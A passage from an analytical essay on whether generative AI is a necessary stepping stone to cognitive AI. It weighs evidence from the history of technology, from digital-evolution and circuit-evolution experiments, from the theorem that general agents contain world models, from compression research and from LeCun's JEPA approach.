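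If the estimates are roughly right, they support Heilbroner's two reasons. Inventions tend to appear soon after the knowledge and parts they need become available, so they arrive in small steps. But inventors who can take only small steps may still have a choice of direction. By the end of the First World War, engineers had three workable ways of transmitting continuous radio waves: an electric arc, a high-frequency alternator and the vacuum tube. The industry chose the tube, and Mokyr sees no obvious technical reason why it could not have built on the arc or the alternator.

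Thirty of the 166 inventions in Potter's data were exceptions, arriving on average more than a century after they became plausible. General anaesthesia was among the slowest. Chemists first made ether in 1540, but surgeons did not operate with it until 1842. Mokyr thinks they could have done so a century earlier, which would have put anaesthesia before Watt's steam engine instead of long after it. An invention that could have arrived at any time over several centuries has no fixed place in the order of inventions from that period.

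Predictability is the weakest of Heilbroner's three pieces of evidence. He himself cited a catalogue of embarrassing forecasts, and thought that forecasters predicted broad capabilities better than specific machines. But a forecast of a capability can be right however people achieve it. European navigators found their latitude at sea using Greek geometry and Ptolemaic astronomy, while Chinese navigators found theirs without either. A medieval forecaster who predicted that sailors would learn to find their latitude would have been right in both places without knowing how they would do it.

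### Inventions on separate continents

A better test would compare societies that had little or no contact. Kelly tries this with prehistoric inventions, since ideas then took centuries to cross a continent and almost never crossed an ocean. He starts from the archaeologist John Troeng's catalogue of 53 innovations, not counting farming, that appeared independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also made 22 of them.

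With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the inventions appeared in each region. He reports a coefficient of 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 when he includes the Americas. A coefficient of 1 would be a perfect match, and anything above 0.5 is better than chance. Control of fire came before knifepoints everywhere, and knifepoints came before burials. Kelly concludes that the large-scale course of technology is predetermined.

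This is the best evidence for a common order, and it is impressive given how loosely archaeologists can date inventions. But the catalogue contains only inventions that people made in all three regions. It leaves out any invention that a region skipped, so we can't use it to estimate how often societies skip stages.

A high coefficient also allows exceptions. If chance gives 0.5, as Kelly describes, we can read the coefficient roughly as the share of pairs that appear in the same order. Fifty-three inventions form 1,378 pairs, so a coefficient of 0.93 would mean that nearly 100 pairs sometimes appear in the opposite order. Neither invention in such a pair can be a prerequisite of the other.

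Technologies can arrive in the same order every time without the later ones depending on the earlier ones. Kelly notes that rock art always came before sewing, although he knows of no obvious reason why it should. People everywhere tend to do easier or more urgent things sooner. Most children can walk before they can read, but a child who never walks can still learn to read. Similarly, generative AI could come before cognitive AI in every possible history just because imitating text is easier than acting competently in an unfamiliar world.

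### Skipped stages

People have skipped quite a few technological stages, though always with something else in place. Nobody should be able to do this if each stage must follow from the one before.

| Case | What people skipped | What they still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ironworking in much of sub-Saharan Africa | A bronze age | Iron ore, charcoal and furnaces hot enough for smelting |
| Wheeled figurines in ancient Mesoamerica | Wheeled transport | Small wheels and axles; useful carts would also have needed something to pull them |
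| Mobile phones in poorer countries | A landline in the home | Electricity, masts and factories to make the phones |
| The first steam engines | The theory of thermodynamics | Knowledge of air pressure, and of the vacuum that steam leaves when it condenses |
| Canned food, from 1795 | Any knowledge of bacteria | Experience that heating food in sealed containers preserves it |

African ironworking is the clearest exception to the three-age sequence of stone, bronze and iron. That sequence describes Europe and the Near East fairly well, but in much of Africa iron followed stone directly. Iron smelters needed a very hot furnace and the skill to control it, and working copper or bronze was only one way to acquire that skill. Archaeologists disagree about whether ironworking began independently in Africa, which weakens the case. Some think it spread from elsewhere, perhaps from people who had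 worked bronze first.

Mobile phones are also weak evidence that inventors can skip a stage, and the weakness is easier to see. A family in Kenya can buy a mobile phone without ever having had a landline, but the engineers who developed mobile networks lived in countries with extensive landline networks. Skipping a stage is much easier for users than for inventors. Whether generative AI must come first is a question about inventors, so a country that adopts cognitive AI without ever having used chatbots would not answer it.

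Kelly doubts that even the users skipped very much. Around 2010, he found that landlines were spreading along with mobile phones in China, India, Brazil and Africa, partly because new customers came to want faster internet connections. He also mentions an attempt to computerise every hospital in Ethiopia, which failed because the hospitals had no reliable electricity. Electricity was certainly a prerequisite for the hospital computers, but if copper wires follow mobile phones into a country, they can't have been a prerequisite for using the phones there.

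Having a component doesn't guarantee the next invention, as wheeled figurines from Mesoamerica and the late arrival of the wheeled suitcase show. The people who made the figurines understood the wheel but didn't develop wheeled transport, probably in part because the region had no large draught animals.

The steam engine and canned food suggest that engineers can often build things without a theory, though the results may be worse and harder to improve. Nicolas Appert, who invented canning, did not know what spoiled food, so he heated it far more than necessary and it tasted bad. Mokyr thinks that techniques people understand so little tend to stop improving. Steam engines improved more easily once nineteenth-century physicists had worked out how heat becomes work.

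Heilbroner's own paper includes another example, a complaint by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan that engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices and the typesetting machine with making great newspapers possible. Japan had both women office workers and great newspapers with almost no help from either machine.

### Replaying the history of the telegraph

Historians can ask what else was available when a technology appeared, as Mokyr does for the telegraph. In 1819 the Danish physicist Hans Oersted noticed that an electric current moves a compass needle, and within a few decades Charles Wheatstone in England and Samuel Morse in America had built practical electromagnetic telegraphs.

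The telegraph might have been developed even without Oersted's discovery. Inventors were also working on telegraphs that signalled through the chemical effects of a current. A Catalan scientist proposed one as early as 1795, and experiments continued into the 1840s. Mokyr thinks chemical telegraphs could have succeeded if the electromagnetic version had not been so much better.

If nobody had invented the battery either, the electric telegraph would have been impossible. France already had Claude Chappe's semaphore system, in which operators relayed visual signals along a chain of towers. In good conditions a signal travelled from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes, while a rider took two days. At its peak the network had 530 stations and covered 5,000 miles. Semaphore might then have become the normal means of long-distance communication, without anyone knowing of a better alternative.

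Whether a technology is a prerequisite depends on how one defines the goal, and this is also true for cognitive AI. Sending fast long-distance messages required neither electromagnetism nor the battery, because the semaphore could do it. But the semaphore probably couldn't provide a network that works at night and in fog, and electricity looks much harder to avoid for that goal.

Mokyr doesn't think everything has a substitute. Chinese scholars understood magnetism well, and by the ninth century they knew that a compass needle points slightly away from true north. But they did not discover electricity, and he doubts they would have built an electric telegraph without contact with the West. He therefore thinks that replaying only the inventions, with the same stock of knowledge, would give results that differ in detail but not in essence, while letting the knowledge vary as well could lead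 to a very different technological world.

A longer replay of history is also less likely to reach the same outcome. A chain of ten steps, each with a 95% chance of following from the last, has only about a 60% chance of reaching the end. Mokyr judges that Western industrial technology was fairly improbable as of 1400 and quite probable as of 1800. His judgement relies on informed speculation, especially about China, and other historians would give different odds.

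In a later essay, *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a view between Kelly's and Mokyr's. He expects the major technological paradigms to appear eventually in almost any history, but thinks their timing, order and details could vary a great deal. If he is right, generative AI and cognitive AI could both be close to inevitable without either having to come first.

### From water wheels to solar panels

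Energy is the example people most often apply to AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared the human-made data used in pretraining to fossil fuels, which are also in limited supply. Patel adds that fossil fuels were still not a dead end, because nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels and fusion plants. He writes that we had to use a "cheap, convenient, plentiful intermediary", and he thinks human data may give AI a similar start.

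Heilbroner makes a similar claim, that hydroelectric power had to follow steam. We can check both claims by asking what each technology took from coal and steam.

A hydroelectric plant contains a turbine, a generator and wire, and usually a dam, none of which is a steam engine or part of one. Water power developed separately, and according to Mokyr, it accounted for much of the eighteenth century's progress in power technology. The engineer John Smeaton improved the water wheel while others were improving steam engines, and Benoît Fourneyron later developed the water turbine. The knowledge behind the generator came from Oersted and Michael Faraday, who worked with batteries, magnets and coils.

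Steam contributed to hydroelectricity by supplying tools and capital. Coal-fired furnaces made cheap iron, steam engines drove factories and pumped out mines, and railways carried heavy parts to remote valleys. Industry also produced much of the wealth that paid for the dams. Heilbroner's point about material competence applies here, but only to the cheap metal, precise tools and large amounts of capital that the steam age supplied. Water wheels could also drive workshops and bellows, and charcoal could smelt iron. A country with plenty of rivers and forests might have built a small hydroelectric plant that way, though probably much later.

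Solar panels are a harder test. They contain silicon, glass and metal, but no part that burns coal. Smelters need carbon to extract silicon from quartz, but charcoal can supply it. Solar panels also require demanding physics. In Potter's analysis, the transistor depended on the quantum theory of how electrons behave in solids, and silicon solar cells draw on much the same knowledge. Making panels in large numbers also takes pure materials, reliable electricity and a large industrial economy to supply them.

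Patel is surely right that nobody could have made that jump directly in 1800. But a slower route might have gone from water wheels to hydroelectricity, then electric furnaces, and eventually solar panels. If, for illustration, solar power requires an economy 100 times the size of the one in 1800, getting there takes about 156 years at 3% annual growth and about 463 years at 1%. If fossil fuels account for the difference in growth rates, they made solar power possible about three centuries sooner but were not a prerequisite for it.

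The slower route might also have failed. Rivers and forests are limited, and an economy that depends on them could stop growing long before it could support a semiconductor industry. Mokyr expects that without the breakthroughs of the past two centuries, wars and population pressure would have kept undoing any growth. No known society has industrialised fully without fossil fuels, but none has had to try. Patel's claim is therefore plausible if it means necessary in practice, but nobody has shown that it holds strictly.

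The comparison with AI is also inexact. Coal helped to build the factories that make solar panels, but the panels do not contain it. A system that starts from a pretrained model keeps much of what the model learned from human data, so it depends on that data more directly than solar panels depend on coal. This is true only of systems built that way. The fuel in Sutskever's analogy is human data, which a laboratory could also use to train a different kind of system.

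## Needing some earlier stage without needing a particular one

A stepping stone is an earlier technology that made a later one easier to reach. Unlike a prerequisite, it may have substitutes. Someone who can't jump across a stream needs some stones to step on, but may not need any particular one.

The claim that every route to a technology passes through some intermediate stage is easy to confuse with the claim that one particular stage lies on every route. Suppose people can reach a technology through stages A and B, B and C, or A and C. Every route requires two earlier stages, but people could skip any one of the three stages and still reach the technology.

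Researchers can rerun small artificial histories on a computer, changing the conditions each time, although nobody can rerun the real history of technology with one invention missing.

### Evolving a hard function from easier ones

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used software called Avida, in which short computer programs copy themselves, make copying errors and compete for space. Each program, or "digital organism", is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The common ancestor had 50 instructions. It needed 15 of them to copy itself efficiently, and the other 35 did nothing.

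The researchers gave extra processing time to organisms that could perform any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The hardest function, EQU ("equals"), outputs a 1 wherever two strings match and a 0 wherever they differ. If the strings begin 1100 and 1010, the correct answer begins 1001. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic, so organisms had to build all nine functions out of it. It outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise.

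Performing a function multiplied an organism's processing speed by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of nand operations the function requires. The two easiest functions doubled the speed, and EQU, which requires five operations, multiplied it by 32. Organisms received no reward for an answer with even one wrong digit.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
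|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler eight | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

There are 36 ways to remove the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions, and the researchers ran ten populations for each. In each case, at least one population evolved EQU. The drop from 46% to 34% could be chance, but the missing rewards may also have made EQU somewhat harder to reach. When only EQU earned a reward, no population evolved it, even though these populations tried more programs on average (21.5 million, against 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards).

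Arithmetic shows why the easier functions helped so much. Suppose a function needs three particular changes, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning up on any try. Getting all three at once takes about a billion tries. If each change is useful enough to survive until the next one turns up, getting all three takes only about 3,000 tries.

In the 23 successful populations, the immediate parent of the first organism to perform EQU could already perform at least four of the eight simpler functions, and typically seven. But each of the eight was missing from at least one parent, so Lenski and colleagues conclude that no particular simpler function was essential.

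That claim is slightly stronger than their evidence supports. They removed the reward for a function, but organisms could still evolve the function by chance, so this is a milder intervention than the deletion test. A parent that lacked a function could also have had ancestors that used it. In one population that the researchers traced step by step, a harmful mutation knocked out one of the two easiest functions, and the next mutation produced EQU. When they reversed the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared. The experiment shows that no particular simpler function had to be useful in its own right. It doesn't show how few useful functions would have been enough, because the researchers never removed the rewards for three to seven of the eight.

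In the population the researchers traced, the first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and replacing any one of 35 of them with a blank destroyed the function. Those 35 were essential only to that design, since other populations reached EQU with different programs. But every program that performs EQU has to use the nand instruction, so nand is a true prerequisite within Avida.

Lenski also runs a long experiment on living bacteria, and its results suggest that particular histories matter more. According to National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old*, his team keeps 12 flasks and freezes samples every 500 generations, so it can thaw the ancestors and compare them with their descendants. In 2003 the team found that the bacteria in one flask had gained the ability to feed on citrate, which the species normally can't do when oxygen is present. The Panda's Thumb's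 *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (2008) explains that this ability depended on earlier mutations, probably neutral ones, that had accumulated in that population by chance. Two populations could therefore look equally fit even though only one had the mutations it needed to evolve the new ability. But because only one of the 12 populations succeeded, we can't tell whether other histories would also have worked.

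### Building adders out of a single gate

Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, ran a similar experiment with circuits in place of organisms. They started with one component, a NAND gate, the hardware equivalent of Avida's nand instruction. At each step, their program wired two to 12 existing components together at random and compared the result with a list of "needs", which ranged from flipping a single bit to adding two 8-bit numbers. If the new circuit came closer to meeting a need than any earlier one, or did the same job with fewer parts, the program kept it as a component for later circuits. The program could therefore keep a partly correct circuit, which was impossible in Avida.

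Within 250,000 steps, the basic version had built circuits that could add two 4-bit numbers or test whether they were equal, although no single run produced everything. With a shorter list of needs chosen to lead towards addition, the program built an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. It is very unlikely to have found this adder by chance, because a circuit with that many inputs and outputs can behave in more than 10¹⁷⁷'⁵⁵⁴ different ways.

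Arthur and Polak then removed one intermediate goal, the full adder, from the shorter list. A full adder is a circuit that handles one column of a sum by adding two digits and a carry. Without that goal, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. Removing a single reward had never had such a drastic effect in Avida. The difference probably arose because the shorter list contained little else that led towards addition, while Avida's simpler functions shared many of the same instructions and could replace one another.

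Even so, a finished full adder was not a prerequisite for the 2-bit adder. When the full adder was on the list of goals, some runs found the 2-bit adder first, because circuits that only partly worked as full adders were useful for building it. The program needed some goal that led it to keep those partial circuits, and the full adder was one such goal. An engineer who understands binary arithmetic could also draw a 2-bit adder directly from NAND gates, so the million failed steps had more to do with random search than with adders.

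Other parts of the process were replaceable too. In some runs the program invented implication ("if A, then B") before the simpler operation of negation, and then built heavily on implication. When Arthur and Polak started from an implication gate instead of a NAND gate, equally complicated circuits evolved. But the program did worse when they replaced the intermediate goals with arbitrary ones of the same size, so intermediate goals apparently need to have something in common with the goals they lead to.

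### The adjacent possible and its equation

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. ProSocial World (2025) gives the example that hundreds of thousands of years ago, axes with handles were in the adjacent possible but trains were not. The steam engine later made locomotives possible, and locomotives made trains possible.

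Kauffman and others turned this theory of the adjacent possible (TAP) into an equation. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, write it as

*M(t+1) = M(t) · (1 − μ) + Σᵢ αᵢ · C(M(t), i)*

Here *M(t)* is the number of things that exist at step *t*, and *μ* is the fraction that disappear at each step. *C(M, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *M*, and *αᵢ* is the share of those combinations that produce something new. The sum runs from pairs up to the combination of all *M* things.

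If nothing disappears and every combination works, two things become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. If only one combination in 100 works, the number of things barely changes for most of the first 85 steps and then explodes. If one in 10,000 works, this happens after about 7,800 steps. The growth is so sudden because each new thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations.

We can't use the equation to determine whether a particular technology is a prerequisite, because it counts technologies without distinguishing between them. Suppose we start with ten technologies and one combination in 10,000 works. The explosion then comes after about 20 steps. Deleting any one of the ten, whether it's the wheel or the beach ball, delays the explosion to about step 34.

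*Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023), a book that Kauffman co-wrote, applies a version of the equation to 2,000 years of world economic output and to US patents from 1835 to 2010. It treats the Industrial Revolution as a combinatorial explosion that was inevitable once the process had begun.

The economist Arthur Diamond (2026), in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, calls this curve-fitting. Koppl and colleagues set the chance that a plausible combination becomes a valuable new good at 0.0006, and they assume that nobody ever combines more than four goods at once. Diamond argues that they chose such values to produce the right curve, without independent evidence. He offers the pencil as a counterexample to the limit of four, since it contains wood, paint, graphite, a brass band and an eraser. This is a weak example, because in the model people could join the wood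 and graphite first and add the other parts later.

His broader criticism is more convincing. Cortês and colleagues find that these equations typically produce a long plateau followed by an explosion, so reproducing that general shape is not much of an achievement. Reproducing the date of the explosion would be more impressive, but the date depends heavily on the chosen values, as the jump from 85 steps to 7,800 shows. Kauffman and his co-authors themselves call the equation "simplistic and deterministic" in *Biocosmology* (2022).

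Diamond also objects that the theory gives too little weight to people's decisions. North and South Korea had the same technologies within reach in 1945, but only the South became a technological power. He argues that entrepreneurs can go beyond the adjacent possible by making the missing parts themselves. The company Tolaram, for example, built a deep-water port, a water treatment plant and a power plant so that it could make noodles in Nigeria. Tesla improved batteries and charging stations when the existing ones were not good enough for its cars.

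These cases are good evidence against inevitability, because Tolaram could have given up, but weaker evidence that anyone can skip a stage. Tolaram still needed electricity before it could run a factory, but it didn't wait for someone else to supply it.

### From circuits to AI research

The two computer experiments make it believable that nobody could have gone from the first neural networks to cognitive AI without building something simpler and useful on the way. They give much less support to the claim that the intermediate step had to be generative AI. A robot that learns to handle unfamiliar objects or a program that learns to play many different games might also have been a useful intermediate step.

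Someone who thinks generative AI was indispensable could argue that it is like the nand instruction in Avida, which every successful program has to use. That would be a claim of strict necessity, and it requires an argument about what cognition must contain. They could also argue that generative AI is like the full-adder goal on Arthur and Polak's shorter list, which was the only thing within reach that led in the right direction. That is closer to a claim of practical necessity, and it requires evidence that the other candidates were out of reach or did not lead toward more advanced cognitive AI.

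Even the claim that some useful intermediate stage was needed may not fully apply to research. Evolution in Avida can't favour a change because of what it might lead to later, but people can spend years on a part that is useless by itself if they know what it is for. In the example with three changes, someone who knew which three to look for could keep the first two without any reward, and would still need only about 3,000 tries. Arthur and Polak acknowledge that inventors rarely combine components at random, and that real needs aren't posted in a list.

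But planning several steps ahead requires a fairly good idea of the final design. An engineer can plan an adder because the rules of addition are known. Researchers still disagree about the basic design of cognitive AI, so they are somewhere between that engineer and a program that wires gates together at random. The less they know about the design, the more they have to rely on intermediate systems that work well enough to show they are getting closer to it.

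Arthur and Polak's program could also check every output of a new circuit against the correct answers, and no comparable test exists for cognitive AI. Addition also divides into columns that all work the same way. When Arthur and Polak set targets without such a regular pattern, their program often failed to reach them, even with all the usual intermediate goals. Nobody knows whether cognition divides into parts as regular as those of addition. If it doesn't, success at simpler tasks may be a poor guide to which systems lead towards cognitive AI, for chatbots as much as for robots.

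## Whether general cognition must contain a generative model

The argument's second premise is that general cognition needs a predictive model of the world. People who accept it often go on to say that cognition needs a generative model, and then that it needs generative AI, but "generative" means something different in each of those two claims.

In the loosest sense, a system is generative if it predicts what will happen, at any level of detail. A driver who expects the car in front to brake predicts this without picturing its number plate. In a stricter sense, the system must produce the data themselves, such as every word of a reply or every pixel of the next video frame. People also use "generative" for the commercial systems called generative AI. ChatGPT is generative in all three senses, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one sense for evidence about another.

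The term "world model" causes similar confusion. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several things called world models, including models of how a situation changes, video generators and learned simulators. It adds that a world model needs to capture only the properties that matter for its purpose. A robot that carries cups has to predict where a cup will go but can ignore the pattern on its side.

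### What a capable agent has to know

Some researchers have doubted that intelligence needs even the loosest kind of model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by sensing and reacting, without representing anything internally.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest formal reply. It proves that any agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment.

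Their proof assumes a simple environment with a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. At each step the agent chooses between two or more actions. The environment then moves to a new state with probability *P(s′ | s, a)*, which depends only on the current state *s* and the action *a*. These probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of these probabilities with bounded error.

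A goal is a list of states to reach or actions to take in a given order, and the length of the list is its depth. Goals can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine, or find an engineer and tell them it is broken". The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal up to depth *n* it must satisfy a regret bound:

*P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible agent succeeds)*

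Here *δ* is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The proof also assumes that the agent always acts the same way in the same circumstances, but it makes no assumptions about how the agent was built or trained.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

Suppose a cup falls over with probability 0.3 each time a robot pushes it, but we don't know this probability. We ask the robot to push the cup ten times, standing it up again after each fall. Before the first push, the robot must press one of two buttons. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and the cup falls at most *r* times, or if it pressed the right button and the cup falls more than *r* times. Its choice of button therefore shows which result it treats as more likely.

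We repeat this for different values of *r*. When *r* is 2, the left button wins 38% of the time and the right button 62%, so a good agent presses the right one. When *r* is 3, the left button wins 65% of the time, so a good agent switches to the left. We can infer from the switch that the cup typically falls about three times in ten, so the probability must be near 0.3. More pushes would give a finer estimate. We could recover the whole set of probabilities, without looking inside the robot, by doing this for every state, action and outcome.

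This also works with imperfect agents. If *δ* is 0.2, the robot still has to press the better button in both cases, because the worse one would reduce its chance of success by 38% in the first case and 46% in the second. A higher failure rate makes the switching point less precise. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate *P̂* is at most

*|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]*

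If an agent achieves goals of depth 101 only half as often as the best possible agent, we can still use its choices to estimate the probability of an outcome whose true probability is 0.5 to within 0.1. If it has the same relative success rate at depth 10,001, we can estimate the probability to within 0.01. An agent that often fails must therefore still contain an accurate model if it can handle very long goals.

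Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training data could handle deeper goals, and the models recovered from those agents were more accurate. The average error shrank roughly as the formula predicts, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals.

They also prove that short-sighted agents need no such model. If all of an agent's goals concern the very next step, it only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work, so nobody can work out the probabilities from its choices. Brooks could therefore be right about a machine that only reacts, but his view is much harder to defend for one that carries out long plans.

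### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is less general than its title suggests. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that act partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half, and to agents that can't fully see the state they are in. But the extension also shows how odd the theorem's goals are. They have no time limit, so after its first choice, an agent that can't see its state can do as well as possible by moving at random. It may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if agents were penalized for being slow. It does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, because an agent can then succeed without knowing the world behind its observations.

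A sceptic could reasonably object that the proof shows agents know probabilities only because it uses goals that require this knowledge. That is a little unfair, since planning often involves choosing the likelier of two routes. But the theorem is less informative about real tasks that differ more from these goals.

Real agents are also better at some goals than others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone, and is not optimal, its failure rate will exceed any fixed limit once the goals are deep enough. They replace the single world model with one that is accurate only in parts. If an agent does well at goals that depend on a particular transition, its choices still reveal that transition's probability accurately, but it can be quite wrong about others. An agent that shops online has to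 know what happens when it logs in or submits an order, but it can be ignorant of much else on the page.

Even with these limits, the theorem is good evidence that a system able to plan over many steps must predict the world in some form. The model it contains is generative in the technical sense, because we can sample from it by picking a next state at random with the probabilities the model assigns. But the samples are states such as "the cup is on the floor", which need not include words or pixels.

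The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent acquired the model, which could have been by predicting text, by reinforcement learning, or from its own play. The model also doesn't have to exist before the agent. Richens and colleagues extract it from an agent that is already competent, so it could have developed as the agent learned to act. An engineer could build the model first and then add a planner, but the proof doesn't require that order or the earlier release of a commercial chatbot.

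The strongest argument for extending the theorem to language is that people are part of the environment. An agent that negotiates contracts needs to predict how people will respond to what it writes. But it may only need to predict whether they will accept an offer, not the exact words of their reply.

A system that meets Genewein and colleagues' standard for AGI would also have to write and converse about as well as an ordinary person, since many cognitive tasks involve language. The finished system would therefore generate text, but it could acquire that ability late, just as children learn to talk after they have learned a good deal about objects and people.

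### Prediction as compression

Another argument for the premise comes from information theory. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) that anyone with a good predictor can build a good compressor, and vice versa. A compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to more likely data. The ideal code length for an item with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits, so an item with a probability of 1/8 should take 3 bits.

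The penalty that developers use to train language models is the same quantity in different units. The trained kettle model gives "hot" a probability of 0.6, "empty" 0.3 and "blue" 0.1, so encoding these words takes 0.74, 1.74 and 3.32 bits respectively. The average is about 1.30 bits, compared with 1.58 before training, so training saves nearly 300 bits over 1,000 sentences.

Arithmetic coding can turn these fractions of a bit into a code. It divides the line from 0 to 1 in proportion to the probabilities, so "hot" gets 0 to 0.6, "empty" gets 0.6 to 0.9 and "blue" gets the rest. To encode "hot" followed by "empty", it takes the stretch from 0 to 0.6, divides it in the same proportions and selects the part for "empty", which is 0.36 to 0.54. The binary code 011 stands for the numbers from 0.375 to 0.5, which all lie inside that part, so three bits are enough for both words. A receiver with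 the same model can reverse the steps.

Delétang and colleagues used this method with Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text. In their results table, it compressed patches of photographs to 48.0% of their original size and recorded speech to 21.0%, although the abstract gives lower figures of 43.4% and 16.4%. By either set of figures, it beat the specialised formats PNG, which reached 58.5% on the images, and FLAC, which reached 30.3% on the speech. This suggests that the model had learned something about finding patterns that was not specific to text. A much smaller model trained only on Wikipedia made the images larger.

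These figures leave out the size of the model. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) acknowledges that a strict count should include it, because the receiver needs the model to decode anything. With Chinchilla included, the compressed photographs took up about 140 times as much space as the originals. The model's size would matter less if the model compressed far more data.

The idea that compression measures intelligence is older than today's language models. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), researchers proposed text compression as a test of intelligence in 1999, and since 2006 the Hutter Prize has rewarded people for compressing part of Wikipedia. The idea is appealing because anyone trying to compress records of chess games as far as possible will eventually have to learn chess. The paper also cites evidence that models which compress better tend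 to do better at other tasks.

But a model that compresses data well may still act badly. Every bit counts equally toward compression, whether or not it matters for a decision. Suppose one second of video from a car takes a million bits, most of them describing leaves, clouds and the texture of the road. One bit might indicate whether the traffic light is about to turn red. A model that becomes 1% better at predicting leaves saves thousands of bits, but a car relying on it could still run the red light.

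A model can also predict records well without being able to predict the effects of an intervention. Open umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but opening one doesn't make it rain. The model in Richens and colleagues' theorem predicts the consequences of the agent's own actions, and a system that only compresses other people's records may not learn to predict them. Even a perfect predictor has to combine its predictions with a goal before it can act well. For example, a predictor trained on beginners' chess games would accurately predict beginners' blunders.

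Delétang and colleagues found that compression doesn't guarantee good writing. They turned gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, into a text generator by treating shorter codes as higher probabilities. Gzip can compress Wikipedia to about a third of its size, but when they used it to continue an article about the House of Lords, it produced nearly random letters.

### Predicting an abstract version of the future

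Yann LeCun introduced the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) in 2022 as an alternative to generative models. A generative video model has to fill in the missing pixels, including many that nobody could predict. A JEPA is designed to ignore details like the leaves by predicting only an abstract representation of the missing part, which can omit them.

The system contains an encoder, *f*, which turns a piece of video into a list of numbers, and a predictor, *g*. Training hides part of the video. If *x* is the visible part and *y* is the hidden part, the basic objective is to make this distance small:

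*‖ g(f(x)) − f(y) ‖*

A generative model would compare its prediction with *y* itself, but a JEPA compares its prediction with *f(y)*, the encoder's output. If the encoder omits the leaves, the predictor can therefore omit them too without increasing its error.

However, the system can reduce the distance to zero without learning anything. If the encoder turns every video into the same list of numbers, the predictor can always give that list as its answer. This is called representation collapse. Generative models can't reach zero error this way, because the pixels of different videos remain different whatever the model does.

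One common remedy uses a second copy of the encoder to produce the targets. This copy is a slow-moving average of the main encoder, and training doesn't directly adjust it to make the prediction easier. Another remedy adds a penalty if the representations of different videos become too similar. The slow copy works well in practice, but collapse would still give a perfect score on the basic objective, so developers have to prevent it by design.

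The best-known results come from V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun worked there. Its developers pretrained it on more than a million hours of internet video. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that it correctly identified the movement in 77.3% of clips on a standard test. It scored 39.7% on another test, which involved predicting what a person in a kitchen would do next, meaning roughly that the right action was among its five best guesses about 40% of the time.

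The developers then trained a version that takes a robot's actions into account, using only 62 hours of robot video. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this version could control robot arms to grasp and move objects in places it had not seen before. It planned by predicting the results of different actions, but people still had to supply the intermediate goals.

V-JEPA 2 is a counterexample to the claim that planning requires a model that produces full data, although only for fairly simple physical tasks. It doesn't show that a system can do without human-made data, because people filmed and uploaded most of the videos on the internet. To have it answer questions about videos, the researchers combined its encoder with a language model.

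If Richens and colleagues are right, a much more capable JEPA would probably also have to represent how likely different futures are, at least where its goals depend on this. It would then contain a generative model of abstract states, and a defender of the premise could claim that LeCun had built a generative model. That claim would mean fairly little, since the system still couldn't produce a picture or an essay.

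LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to pursue this approach, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. He accepts that language models will become more useful for tasks such as writing code, but still called them a dead end in July 2026, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). That month, his colleague Pascale Fung claimed that JEPA has a structural advantage over generative world models, according to Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*.

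AMI has plenty of money to test that claim. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new investment. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, warned that the company was starting with fundamental research and would not have a product within months.

By late 2026 AMI seems to have shown the public little beyond its funding, staff and plans. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) takes its title from a TechCrunch story of 18 September. Private results might be better, but for now the public case that JEPA could lead to cognitive AI depends mostly on V-JEPA 2 and similar research models, which are far from that goal.

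### Brains as evidence

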